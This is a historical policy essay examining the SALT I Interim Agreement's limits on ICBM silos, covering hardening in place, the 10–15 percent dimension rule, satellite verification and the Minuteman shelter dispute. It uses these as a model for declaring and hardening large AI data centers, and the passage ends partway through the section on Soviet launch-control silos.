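# The SALT I rules on missile silos as a model for hardening and declaring AI data centers

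## Background on silos, satellites and data centers

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, together known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. One of them, the Interim Agreement, barred both countries for five years from starting new underground silos for land-based nuclear missiles. Each could keep strengthening its existing silos, and each promised not to hide its work from the other's satellites.

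The question is whether states could adapt that bargain to the large data centers that train and run AI systems. Owners would be allowed to harden existing sites in place against attack, and governments would have to declare any new or buried capacity. This would be a fairly loose adaptation of SALT I, which banned new silos outright and did not require states to declare anything.

### Silos and hardness

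An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach the other power's homeland. A silo launcher is an underground shaft that stores one ICBM and serves as its launch tube. The United States built 1,000 silos for its Minuteman missile. Workers lowered a steel liner 62 feet long into the ground and poured concrete around it. According to Brookings, the designers meant the silo to survive anything but a direct hit, which earlier above-ground launch sites could not. The door on top is a reinforced concrete slab three and a half feet thick that weighs more than ninety tons, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*. It lies flush with the ground, so a blast wave has no wall to push against.

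Hardening a silo means changing it so that it survives a larger or closer explosion. The Air Force did this at existing Minuteman silos. *Launch Facility Contruction FE Warren AFB 1964*, an unofficial history of the sites around one Wyoming base, lists the work: ten more inches of concrete on the door and the apron around it, a stronger mechanism to move the door when debris lies on top, and a tougher antenna in a housing level with the ground. A companion page, *LF Silo Liner Excavation*, records that crews also fitted a debris collector to the door and installed a ring to protect against electromagnetic pulse, the surge that a nuclear explosion sends through wiring.

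Concrete does little against ground shock, the violent shaking that travels through the soil. Engineers protect against it with shock isolation, hanging whatever is fragile from springs or shock absorbers so that the walls can jolt without breaking what is inside. In the underground control centers, the two-person crew sat in a capsule that hung from shock absorbers inside four feet of reinforced concrete, according to *Minuteman Missile*. "Hardening in place" means strengthening an existing site without relocating it or increasing its capacity, and this work fit that definition because it moved no silos and added no missiles.

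Engineers express hardness in pounds per square inch (psi) of overpressure, the amount by which the pressure in a blast wave exceeds normal air pressure (about 14.7 psi at sea level). If a silo is rated at 1,000 psi, for example, its builders expect it to work after a blast wave of that strength, which would put 72 tons on every square foot of its door. Overpressure falls with distance from the explosion, so an attacker's warhead has to land closer to disable a silo with a higher rating.

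The psi figure is a shorthand, and it is less certain than it looks. A site can also fail because of shaking, debris or electromagnetic pulse. For very hard designs, American engineers relied largely on analysis and extrapolated from underground nuclear tests and simulations with conventional explosives. Governments also keep the figures secret. In a chapter of the Pentagon's official history from the OSD Historical Office, censors blacked out a psi value, apparently for Soviet silos. According to the next sentence, which they left in, the 656 missiles on American submarines were close to useless against those silos.

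### Why the negotiators counted launchers

Missiles are hard to count from orbit because they can sit in a factory, in a shed or on a train, and a closed silo door looks the same whether or not there is a missile underneath. Silos are much easier to count because building one requires digging a very large hole and trucking in steel and concrete over many months, and the finished silo stays in one place for decades.

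In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic delivery vehicles, meaning the missiles and bombers themselves. The Soviet government turned it down, purportedly because checking it would have taken extensive inspections on Soviet soil. Sidney Graybeal, who worked on the US preparations for SALT from 1964, suspected that the Soviet Union also refused because it was behind at the time and did not want to negotiate from weakness. Around 1966, he said, officials in Washington shifted their attention from delivery vehicles to launchers, because the United States could monitor launchers more readily with its national technical means. Graybeal gave this account to senators in a secret hearing that the administration soon declassified at their request, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

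National technical means, a phrase that later went into the treaty text, are a state's own remote monitoring tools, mainly satellites, which it uses without entering the other state's territory. They also include ground stations and other equipment that can pick up the radio signals a missile sends during a test flight. The term was a euphemism. Both countries had been flying spy satellites for more than a decade and neither discussed them in public, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history that draws on declassified records.

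In the 1960s the United States relied mainly on two satellite programs to find and examine Soviet missile sites. CORONA, which returned its first film in August 1960, photographed huge areas at low resolution and found the sites. GAMBIT, from 1963, took detailed pictures of a small number of them. By 1968 analysts were confident enough to state without qualification that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. This is a stronger claim than saying that certain sites have been found, because it holds only if the satellites have photographed everywhere a new complex could be and a complex is too big to miss in the pictures.

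The American negotiating position depended heavily on that kind of coverage. In the spring of 1969, the Nixon administration canceled HEXAGON, a planned satellite that would combine CORONA's reach with detail close to GAMBIT's. Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had worked on the planning for SALT, then wrote a series of papers pointing out that the US proposals depended on photographs from HEXAGON. Nixon reversed the cancellation. The people who ran the satellites had less confidence in them than the diplomats did. According to The Space Review, an officer at the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, wrote during the talks that a colleague should temper the optimism about what its systems could do.

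### The two agreements

The SALT I talks opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors against incoming missiles, and later to 100. The *Interim Agreement*, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972, froze the number of ICBM launchers for five years and capped missile submarines and their launch tubes while the two governments negotiated a more complete agreement. The freeze held the United States at 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union at 1,618. Neither number appears in the text, which only commits the two sides not to start any more fixed launchers after 1 July 1972. The Soviet total was an American estimate that included launchers still under construction. The United States could manage without a Soviet declaration because it already had a count from its satellites.

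The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The lack of a warhead limit mattered a great deal because, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out, both countries could enlarge their forces within the freeze by fitting MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which are several separately aimed warheads on one missile. The United States had put the first ICBM of this kind, the Minuteman III, into service in 1970 with three warheads. Replacing a single-warhead missile with a Minuteman III tripled the number of warheads in a silo without changing the number of launchers.

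Satellites were little help with this problem. In 1969 American officials considered a ban on testing MIRVs, and Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office tried to find a definition that the United States could verify. He and his colleagues failed, he reported. A MIRV test releases several objects in space, but so did American spy satellites, which dropped their exposed film back to Earth in capsules; HEXAGON would carry four of them. No outside measurement, such as an object's weight or the moment of its release, could reliably distinguish a film capsule from a warhead. Both sides could therefore check the number of launchers, but that number was only a rough guide to each side's destructive power.

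### AI data centers

A large AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Its computer halls hold rows of metal cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack contains 72 AI chips, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI.) Engineers pack the chips this tightly so they can exchange data quickly.

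A data center gets its electricity from the public grid through a substation, from gas turbines on or near the site, or from both. Diesel generators usually stand by in case the main supply fails, and some sites add large battery banks.

Almost all of that power ends up as heat, which has to leave the building. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates on top of the chips and carries the heat out of the rack to a separate water loop. The water carries it outside to the heat rejection equipment (chillers, cooling towers and pipes), which releases it into the air. An air-cooled chiller works much like a refrigerator with large fans. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some of the water. At these power densities the equipment has to sit in the open air, where satellites can photograph it.

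A Minuteman silo could stay shut under its concrete door until launch, but a data center has to release heat for as long as it runs. Hardening the computer halls with thick concrete would still leave the chillers, pipes and power lines to protect.

One measure of a site's size is the megawatt (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone. At peak, the whole facility typically needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much because of cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a facility needs 2.44 watts in total for each watt that goes into the chips, once the rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling are included, so the chips use about 41% of the total.

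The second unit is the H100-equivalent, a measure of computing power. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as defined in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A rough rule of one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, with supporting equipment included, is good enough for most purposes. Real sites scatter around it:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
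|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (Memphis, Tennessee) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene (Texas) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |

The first two columns of figures are Epoch AI estimates, and the last column is one divided by the other. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing power, because the two sites use different chips. This is a milder form of the MIRV problem. Someone outside the fence can estimate the megawatts from the cooling equipment, but how much computing those megawatts support depends on what is in the racks, and an owner can swap the racks without changing the building.

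The published estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, that range is about 890 to 1,740 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

Data center sites also grow quickly. Builders began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, next to an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 239 MW by October 2025, 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by June 2026. The estimate of 1,246 MW dates from early December. On 6 December Elon Musk, whose company owns the site, announced that its capacity would double in about thirty days, according to TMTPost's news item *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. That would bring it to roughly 2,500 MW, well above the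 1,531 MW that Epoch AI had projected for early 2027. A silo built for one missile still held one missile five years later, but a data center can grow in place, so any rule about hardening data centers "where they stand" has to fix a site's capacity as well as its location.

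## What the 1972 agreement allowed and banned at a silo

A silo cannot move, but its owner can put a bigger missile in it. The Interim Agreement therefore needed rules about where silos could be and what could go into them. It has only eight articles, and much of the detail on silos is in statements that the negotiators recorded alongside them.

The heads of the two delegations initialed agreed statements. They also recorded common understandings, in which one delegation read out an interpretation and the other confirmed that it shared it. Both governments accepted these. A unilateral statement gave only one delegation's opinion and did not bind the other side, and several things that the United States badly wanted ended up in this form. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) includes all three kinds of statement after the treaty text.

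### No new silos

Article I banned both countries from starting construction of new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. An agreed statement defined these as launchers for missiles that can fly farther than the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the United States mainland and the northwestern edge of the Soviet mainland. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979 but which never entered into force, gives this distance as 5,500 kilometers (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). An underground control center held no missile, so it was not a launcher under this definition and the freeze did not apply to it.

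Another agreed statement let each side finish any launcher under active construction on 26 May, the day the agreement was signed. According to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement*, only the Soviet Union benefited, because the United States had none under construction.

The two dates leave a gap of five weeks. A silo begun in June 1972 would have come too late for the agreed statement and too early for the ban in Article I. The delegations had also agreed that both sides would observe the agreement's prohibitions before it took effect, which it did on 3 October. But Article I only prohibits starts after 1 July, so this did not obviously close the gap. Five weeks is a short time in silo construction, but it could matter a good deal for a data center that grows as fast as Colossus 2.

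The Aerospace Corporation notes that the ban on new starts also prevented relocation, since moving a silo means digging another one. Hardening therefore had to be done "in place". An owner who wanted a stronger silo could not dig one a mile away in better rock and fill in the old hole. SALT II later added an explicit ban on relocating fixed launchers.

Both countries needed silos at test ranges for test flights and crew training, so without a further rule, either could have built operational silos there and called them test silos. The delegations agreed that neither country would significantly increase its number of test and training launchers, and that any construction at the ranges would be only for testing and training. They never put a number on "significant" in this case.

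The number of silos could go down, however, because Article III and an attached protocol let each side trade old launchers for new missile tubes on submarines. The United States could go from 656 tubes to 710 if it retired 54 older ICBM launchers. The Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950 if it retired 210 older launchers, on land or on older submarines. Dismantling had to begin when the replacement submarine started its sea trials.

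The trade removed launchers with little protection. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, prepared for the Moscow summit, describe the older Soviet land-based missiles as large and "soft", meaning poorly protected against attack. The notes add that such missiles are most useful for striking first, presumably because few would survive an attack to strike back.

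### Which changes a silo's owner could make

In Article II, each side promised not to convert launchers for light ICBMs, or for older types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. The United States was worried about the SS-9, the largest and most powerful Soviet missile of the time. Because the agreement also banned new silos, the Soviet Union could have no more SS-9 silos than it had already built or begun.

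Article IV, a single sentence, allows both sides to modernize and replace the missiles and launchers that the agreement covers, subject to its other provisions.

The words "hardening" and "hardness" do not appear in the articles, the protocol or the statements. The agreement allows a silo to be hardened because Article IV permits modernization of launchers as well as missiles, and no clause limits how strong a launcher may be. Crews at the Wyoming sites modernized launchers when they added ten inches of concrete to the silo doors. This work did not create additional launchers or turn light ones into heavy ones.

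The closest the record comes to addressing silo hardening is a unilateral American statement of 9 May about the next round of talks. Gerard Smith, who led the US delegation, said that one aim should be to reduce long-term threats to the survivability of each side's retaliatory forces. He was talking about limits on the weapons that might attack a silo and did not mention strengthening the silo itself.

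Because the agreement permitted hardening only by implication, it set no limit on it and did not require countries to declare it. A country could double the psi rating of every silo it owned without telling anyone, and the other side had no agreed figure to check it against. This suited both governments, which kept such figures secret anyway. SALT I is therefore weak evidence that states can agree on *how much* protection is acceptable, because its negotiators never tried to.

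One agreed statement required that a silo's dimensions not be "significantly increased" during modernization and replacement. A common understanding defined a significant increase as one greater than 10–15 percent of the silo's present dimensions.

Neither statement specifies whether these are inside or outside dimensions. This matters for hardening because a thicker wall or a wider concrete apron makes a silo bigger on the outside without adding room for a missile. The parties settled the point in SALT II by limiting *internal* dimensions, so an owner could add as much concrete around the tube as it wanted. The 1972 negotiators were worried about bigger missiles, which suggests that they also meant internal dimensions.

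Even a limit on a silo's internal dimensions cannot completely separate protection from capacity. Shock isolation needs space between the missile and the wall so that the wall can move without hitting the missile. The same widening could therefore protect the existing missile better or make room for a larger one, and the shaft would look the same in either case.

### How the negotiators arrived at 10–15 percent

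The percentage came very late. By 23 May 1972, three days before the signing, the delegations in Helsinki had agreed to ban any significant increase in silo dimensions but had not defined "significant". Nixon was already in Moscow and wanted more than that.

A missile that lights its engine inside the silo must be much narrower than the shaft to leave room for the exhaust. If compressed gas pushes the missile out before the engine lights, a wider missile can use the same silo. Brezhnev did not see the problem at first. *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood, 2010) quotes a transcript in which he said "very irritably" on 23 May, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes." Kissinger replied that it was more complicated than that.

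The two leaders returned to the subject that evening, according to the American notes in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Nixon's argument was mostly about the US Senate. He proposed defining "significantly" as 15 percent, because otherwise a critic there could claim that modernization would let the Soviet Union double the size of its missiles. He said he did not know whether this was true, but somebody would still have to answer it.

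Nixon first suggested that the United States could make the point in a unilateral statement. Brezhnev objected that this would look like one kind of agreement in Moscow and another in Washington, and he wanted the obligation to apply to both sides. He was willing to consider a percentage and asked whether it should be 5 or 10. Nixon thought it should be 10 or 15, and the smaller the better: "The people would understand 10% but not 30%."

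Brezhnev also noticed that the draft allowed "replacement" as well as "modernization", and he worried that both militaries would use it to replace each missile with a more powerful one, keeping the factories running at full capacity. Kissinger answered that the wording dated from January 1971, and Nixon said the Soviets had proposed it. Brezhnev dropped the objection, but the weakness was real, and a data center rule would share it because owners can replace their racks with more powerful ones.

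By the end of the evening, both leaders had accepted in principle that neither silos nor missiles should grow significantly. Brezhnev wanted to consult his colleagues before settling on a number. Until then, he preferred to keep the Helsinki wording, which covered only silos.

Kissinger then spent much of the next two days on the issue with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers. According to the notes of 25 May in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger arrived with Washington's approval for a Soviet sentence that ruled out any increase in silo size. Gromyko said he wanted to make a concession, and Kissinger replied that he did not want one. Gromyko then proposed adding the word "substantially", which would have turned the flat ban back into a vague one. Kissinger complained that the Soviet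 side was withdrawing from a position he had just cleared with his whole government.

Smirnov had a more serious objection to using a figure. He asked what the two sides would do about an increase of, say, 15½ percent. He thought such precision was out of place in a big document, and he recalled that the Americans had already proposed several versions, some in cubic meters and some in percentages.

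Around midnight Kissinger offered a compromise that kept "significantly" in the text and defined it as 10–15 percent in a separate agreed interpretation. He also pointed out that the United States had not insisted on limiting volume. The meeting ended at 12:32 a.m. without an agreement, and Kissinger did not expect a signing before Sunday, but the agreement was signed that same day, Friday 26 May. Smith read the 10–15 percent sentence into the record, and Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, replied that it matched the Soviet understanding.

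On 23 May, Brezhnev and Nixon both said they wanted a limit on the size of missiles, but the statement their delegations initialed three days later covers only the dimensions of silos.

### What a 15 percent increase adds up to

The 15 percent limit applies to a silo's dimensions, but its volume matters more for a missile. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter. If the diameter grows by 15 percent and the depth stays the same, the volume grows by a factor of 1.15², or about 1.32. If both grow by 15 percent, the factor is 1.15³, or about 1.52.

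| Change to the silo | Volume added at 10% | Volume added at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper only | 10% | 15% |
| Wider only | 21% | 32% |
| Wider and deeper | 33% | 52% |

For example, a silo 4 meters wide and 25 meters deep has a volume of 314 cubic meters. Widening it by 15 percent increases the volume to about 415 cubic meters, and also deepening it by 15 percent increases the volume to about 478.

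The common understanding leaves open which row of the table applies. It limits "dimensions", in the plural, which could mean that each dimension may grow by 15 percent. It also gives a range, 10 to 15 percent, instead of a single maximum. The natural reading is that 15 percent is the ceiling, but then it is unclear why the text mentions 10 percent at all. The permitted increase in volume is between 10 and 52 percent, depending on how one resolves these two questions.

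This differs greatly from what Nixon had described. He thought people would not understand a 30 percent increase, and widening a silo could by itself exceed that. A 15 percent limit on volume would have allowed the diameter to grow by only about 7 percent. When Kissinger gave up the volume limit, he accepted a rule that was two to three times looser at the top end, though nobody does this calculation in the notes of these two meetings.

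SALT II replaced this arrangement with a limit on volume. Under Article IV, neither side could increase a silo's original internal volume by more than 32 percent, whether by widening the silo, deepening it or both. An agreed statement defines "original" as the internal dimensions on 26 May 1972, or on the day the launcher became operational if that was later. Because this baseline was fixed, an owner could not enlarge a silo by 32 percent and then by another 32 percent of the new volume.

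The figure of 32 percent is what one gets from widening a silo by 15 percent, so it is tempting to conclude that the SALT II negotiators simply converted the old rule. They may have. But nothing in the article or in the statements attached to it explains where the number came from, and the arithmetic does not settle it. A 10 percent increase in both dimensions gives 33 percent, which is almost as good a match. (A diameter increase of exactly 15 percent would in fact slightly break the SALT II limit, since 1.15² is 1.3225.)

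The SALT II rule allows a silo's diameter alone to increase by about 14.9 percent, its depth alone by 32 percent, or both by 9.7 percent each. This is much stricter than the most generous reading of the 1972 rule if the silo gets both wider and deeper, but looser if it only gets deeper, since the 1972 limit was at most 15 percent.

Seven years after SALT I, the SALT II negotiators also limited the missiles directly, rather than relying on silo size alone to control what went inside. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM, and a missile generally counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed by more than 5 percent from those of existing types. Like a limit on silo size, a data center rule that limited only the size of a building would not reliably control what was installed in it.

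### Satellites and concealment

Under Article V, each country would check on the other using its own national technical means, in a manner consistent with international law, and would not interfere with the other's. The term included satellites, though the article does not use that word. The promise not to interfere was a considerable step, since neither country officially talked about its satellites.

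Each side also promised not to use deliberate concealment that would impede the other's checking of this agreement. A cloud of construction dust would not count, because it is not deliberate. Hiding the number of warheads on a missile broke no rule, because SALT I did not limit warheads. It also did not limit hardness, so a country could keep the thickness of a silo door secret, provided that the other side could still count the silos and see whether they had grown significantly.

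The third qualification is that neither side had to change its current practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof, for example, could continue to do so. This worried the United States enough that Smith made a unilateral statement on 20 May about the importance of Article V for places where submarines were fitted out or berthed. He got no Soviet commitment in return. The exemption left a lot of room for dispute because neither side had described its practices to the other, and the two governments were soon arguing about shelters over Minuteman silos.

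SALT II kept both the ban on concealment and the exemption for current practice, in almost identical words. Copying the exemption into a rule about data centers would be risky. Data center builders normally put a roof over the computers and generally do not tell outsiders what is in the racks. The exemption would therefore let them keep hiding what another government most wants to know, although the cooling equipment would still be visible.

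Article V has a more basic limitation for verifying silo size. Checking a limit of 10–15 percent requires knowing the silo's original dimensions, which neither side supplied under the agreement. American analysts had to estimate both the original and new sizes from their own intelligence and then compare two uncertain numbers. For a silo 4 meters wide, the full 15 percent is 60 centimeters. Checking that no new silos had been built was much easier.

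### How the administration presented the agreement to Congress

Nixon needed Congress to approve the agreement, which it did on 30 September 1972. He had told Brezhnev that members of the armed services committees would "watch every line" to see which side had gained an advantage. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* set out the criticisms the White House expected and how to answer them.

The main expected criticism was that the freeze left the Soviet Union with more missiles. The suggested answer in the notes was to compare the agreement with what would happen without one. The United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was still expanding, so a freeze stopped Soviet programs without affecting American ones. According to the notes, the Soviet Union may not have intended to exceed its existing numbers, but for five years it now could not do so without breaking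 the agreement.

The notes list MIRVs, a new missile submarine and a new bomber among the American programs that would continue. Minuteman III alone would roughly double the number of warheads on the Minuteman force, from about 1,100 to about 2,100. Silo hardening is not on the list, and the notes do not discuss it elsewhere. They refer several times to "hard-site defense", but this is a different kind of protection, in which short-range interceptors would shoot down warheads on their way to hardened silos. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted it.

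The notes probably omit hardening because they were a guide to answering critics, who were unlikely to complain about a restriction that did not exist. But this means the White House's own brief for the agreement does not present hardening as a benefit, or as part of a bargain in which each side could protect its old silos in return for building no new ones. Such a bargain describes the effect of the clauses fairly well, but there is little evidence that the negotiators thought of it that way, either in the notes or in the records of the Moscow meetings, which are almost entirely about numbers and size.

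A witness whose testimony the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) reprinted objected that the administration's case for the 1972 agreement was "basically promissory", because it rested on the hope that a flawed first step would lead to better agreements. The witness said supporters accepted that the Soviet Union would have many more launchers and much more total payload, but argued that the balance would be worse without an agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* pointed out that the Carter administration later used many of the same arguments for SALT II.

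### What the agreement left out

Article I covered only fixed launchers, so the freeze did not apply to missiles on trucks or trains. The United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify. The Soviet Union replied that neither side had any, so a freeze on existing forces should not cover them, and it also opposed banning them in any later treaty. On 20 May, the US delegation withdrew its proposed ban and declared unilaterally that it would consider deploying mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

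Nixon raised mobile missiles once more with Brezhnev on 23 May, but only to say that they could drop the subject because they had settled the question of missile size. Brezhnev joked that the Soviet Union had plenty of mobile missiles and asked whether Nixon had seen them rolling around the Kremlin. The final text did not include the limit on missile size that Nixon was relying on.

Article II bans converting light ICBM launchers into heavy ones, but the 1972 agreement does not define "heavy" because the two sides could not agree on a definition. On the day of signature, Gerard Smith, the chief U.S. negotiator, said he regretted this. He said the United States would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service on either side. This statement was unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union, which later deployed the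 SS-19, a much bigger missile that it classed as light. SALT II later defined heavy missiles by launch weight and payload, using the SS-19, by then the heaviest light missile in service, as the dividing line.

**Spare missiles.** The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not the number of ICBMs a country could build or store. In principle, a silo could fire one missile and then be reloaded with another. SALT II would have banned storing extra missiles at launch sites and any system for reloading silos quickly.

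**Data exchange.** Neither side had to report how many silos it had, where they were or how large they were. A country had to notify the other side only when it dismantled old launchers in exchange for submarine tubes. It had to do so in good time, under procedures that the two would work out later.

The Moscow records show the problems this caused in talks about submarines. The Soviet side wanted its starting point to be 48 modern submarines. Kissinger said the United States believed the real figure was 41 to 43. The two sides argued about this for hours, and the Soviet negotiators never produced a list. Late on 25 May, when Kissinger mentioned 70 missiles on one class of old Soviet submarine, he added that Smirnov did not have to confirm the figure.

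The two sides did not even have common names for the weapons. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that Smirnov had to ask him what an "H-class" submarine was, since the term was American. It turned out that Smirnov had always meant to include those boats in the total. A short exchange of data would have cleared this up. For SALT II, the parties agreed on a data base of the number of weapons in each category and recorded which Soviet and American names referred to the same weapon (the Soviet RS-18, for example, is the missile Americans call the SS-19).

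Neither country could send inspectors to the other's silos. The Soviet Union had also refused on-site inspection in the discussions about MIRVs. According to *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, the United States had proposed limits on testing and deploying MIRVs, which it considered easiest to verify. The Soviet counterproposal would have limited production and deployment, but verifying a production limit would have required inspectors.

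A government with a question about a photograph could formally raise it only in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US-Soviet body that handled compliance questions. Article VI assigned the commission this role before the two governments set it up on 21 December 1972. Until then, they were to use the SALT delegations or ordinary diplomatic channels.

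## How the rules worked in practice, 1972 to 1979

In 1973, the first full year of the Interim Agreement, each government complained about construction at the other's missile sites. The Soviet Union objected to large shelters that hid Minuteman silos from its satellites, and the United States objected to what looked like new Soviet silos. Each government replied that it was only protecting its existing forces better. This was probably true, but the two governments took until 1977 to settle one complaint and until 1979 to settle the other.

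Most of the public record comes from the American side. The fullest account is a July 1979 State Department report, *Compliance With SALT I Agreements*, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed with its hearing that year. Carter had signed SALT II a month before the report. His administration wanted the Senate to approve the new treaty, so it had good reason to present the old agreement as a success. The secret minutes of a National Security Council (1975) meeting under President Gerald Ford are more candid, and they mostly match the State Department's account of the facts.

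### The Standing Consultative Commission at work

The commission first met in Geneva in the spring of 1973 and had held fifteen sessions by the summer of 1979. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. Graybeal was the first US commissioner, and Robert Buchheim took over in 1977. The commission worked mostly on practical procedures, such as how thoroughly a country had to destroy a launcher before it stopped counting. According to Buchheim, compliance complaints took up a small fraction of the time, and the Soviet side made sure roughly half of them were about the United States.

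An American complaint usually began with an intelligence report. A group of officials from several agencies decided whether the report raised a question under the agreement, and then the president decided whether to put the question to the Soviet Union.

Under the commission's rules, neither side could publish the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal told the Senate committee that this confidentiality let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders declared it a violation. It also allowed blunt language. Buchheim said that Soviet officials tolerated the word "cheating" when it came up in the meetings, but not "out in the street". American officials could also ask about a silo without revealing how well their satellites could see it. Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had stopped the United States from raising a complaint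 or defending its position.

Senators were less happy with the arrangement. Edmund Muskie pointed out that the public heard specific charges of Soviet cheating and only general reassurances in reply, and would tend to believe the charges. Congressional committees received any understandings the commission reached, but not its minutes. The Soviet Union complained about articles in the American press before a special session in early 1975, and complained again in 1978 when the United States published an earlier compliance report.

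The evidence that privacy helped comes mainly from the people who ran the commission. Former members told a reporter in 1983 that it had, in an article preserved by Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. By then the Reagan administration was leaking charges to the press and making little use of the commission. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, also writes that the commission was particularly active under Carter and that Reagan played it down. Comparing the two periods cannot isolate the effect of privacy, because relations between the two countries had worsened for many other reasons.

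### Shelters over Minuteman silos

The Heritage Foundation's *Insuring Survivability* reports that in the early 1970s the Pentagon decided to answer the growing Soviet missile threat partly by hardening the Minuteman silos further. Crews put shelters over the silos because they needed protection from the weather while concrete cured and bonded and during certain kinds of welding, according to a Defense Department paper in Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House file.

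Between 1962 and 1972, crews used shelters of either 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, according to the State Department, they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve of the new shelters stood over silos at any one time, and each stayed in place for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

The Soviet Union complained about the shelters through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the commission in January 1975. It argued that they broke Article V, which banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The United States replied that the shelters were there only because of the weather.

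The word "deliberate" favored the American argument, since nobody seems to have shown that the crews were trying to hide anything. But the Soviet Union also had a reasonable point, because a satellite can't see the work under a roof or show why the roof is there. Graybeal considered this the only real and legitimate Soviet complaint.

Article V also exempted current construction practices, and the United States had used shelters of some kind for a decade. But the new ones were almost four times the size of the largest old ones, so it is debatable whether this was the same practice. The date of the change is also uncertain. According to Connor's file, the design changed in 1972 and there were eight new shelters. The exemption would probably have covered the larger shelters if crews were using them before the agreement, but if they began afterward, the United States had changed its practice.

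The shelters could have hidden a change to an existing silo, such as a wider shaft or a different missile, but not the construction of a new one, which takes many months. Only about one silo in a hundred was covered at once, but the shelters moved from silo to silo. Four shelters that each stayed for four weeks would cover about 50 silos in a year, and twelve that each stayed for ten days would cover nearly 440. Within a few years, a large part of the Minuteman force could have been covered at some point.

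In early 1977 both sides confirmed that neither should use shelters over silos if they impeded verification. The United States then cut the size of its shelters by almost half, but they were still about twice as large as the biggest ones from before 1973. The Soviet side said the smaller shelters still hindered its satellites. The American side answered that it had always complied with the agreement and did not need to do more.

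SALT II then gave the Soviet Union a stronger argument against the shelters. SALT I did not limit MIRVs, so a shelter that hid the replacement of a single-warhead Minuteman II with a three-warhead Minuteman III did not conceal anything the agreement restricted. SALT II would limit launchers for missiles with MIRVs, so it would matter which missile was in each silo. In November 1978, Soviet negotiators said they had trouble telling the two kinds of launcher apart and that the shelters made this worse.

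The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. SALT II includes a common understanding that neither side will put shelters over ICBM silos if they impede verification. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering the treaty, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it remained unratified. The understanding was therefore never part of a treaty in force.

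The dispute never stopped the United States from hardening its silos. The Soviet Union objected to the roofs, not the concrete, and after six years it got the roofs removed. It is harder to judge how much the Americans gave up, because the State Department does not say how much hardening work remained in May 1979. If the crews had nearly finished, the concession was small.

### Soviet launch-control silos

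In early 1973, American analysts saw the Soviet Union start building additional silos at its missile fields, with a different design from its usual missile silos. If they were launchers, they violated Article I, which banned new starts after 1 July 1972. Nixon raised the matter with Brezhnev in Washington that June, and the two governments exchanged several notes. The Soviets answered that the silos were hardened launch-control facilities, equivalent to the underground capsules from which American crews would fire Minuteman missiles.

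More silos of this type appeared in 1973 and 1974, close to older control facilities. American intelligence came to believe the Soviet explanation. At the National Security Council meeting in March 1975, General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Soviet Union was also installing tunnels, underground buildings and a great deal of electronic equipment, which would be a very expensive disguise.

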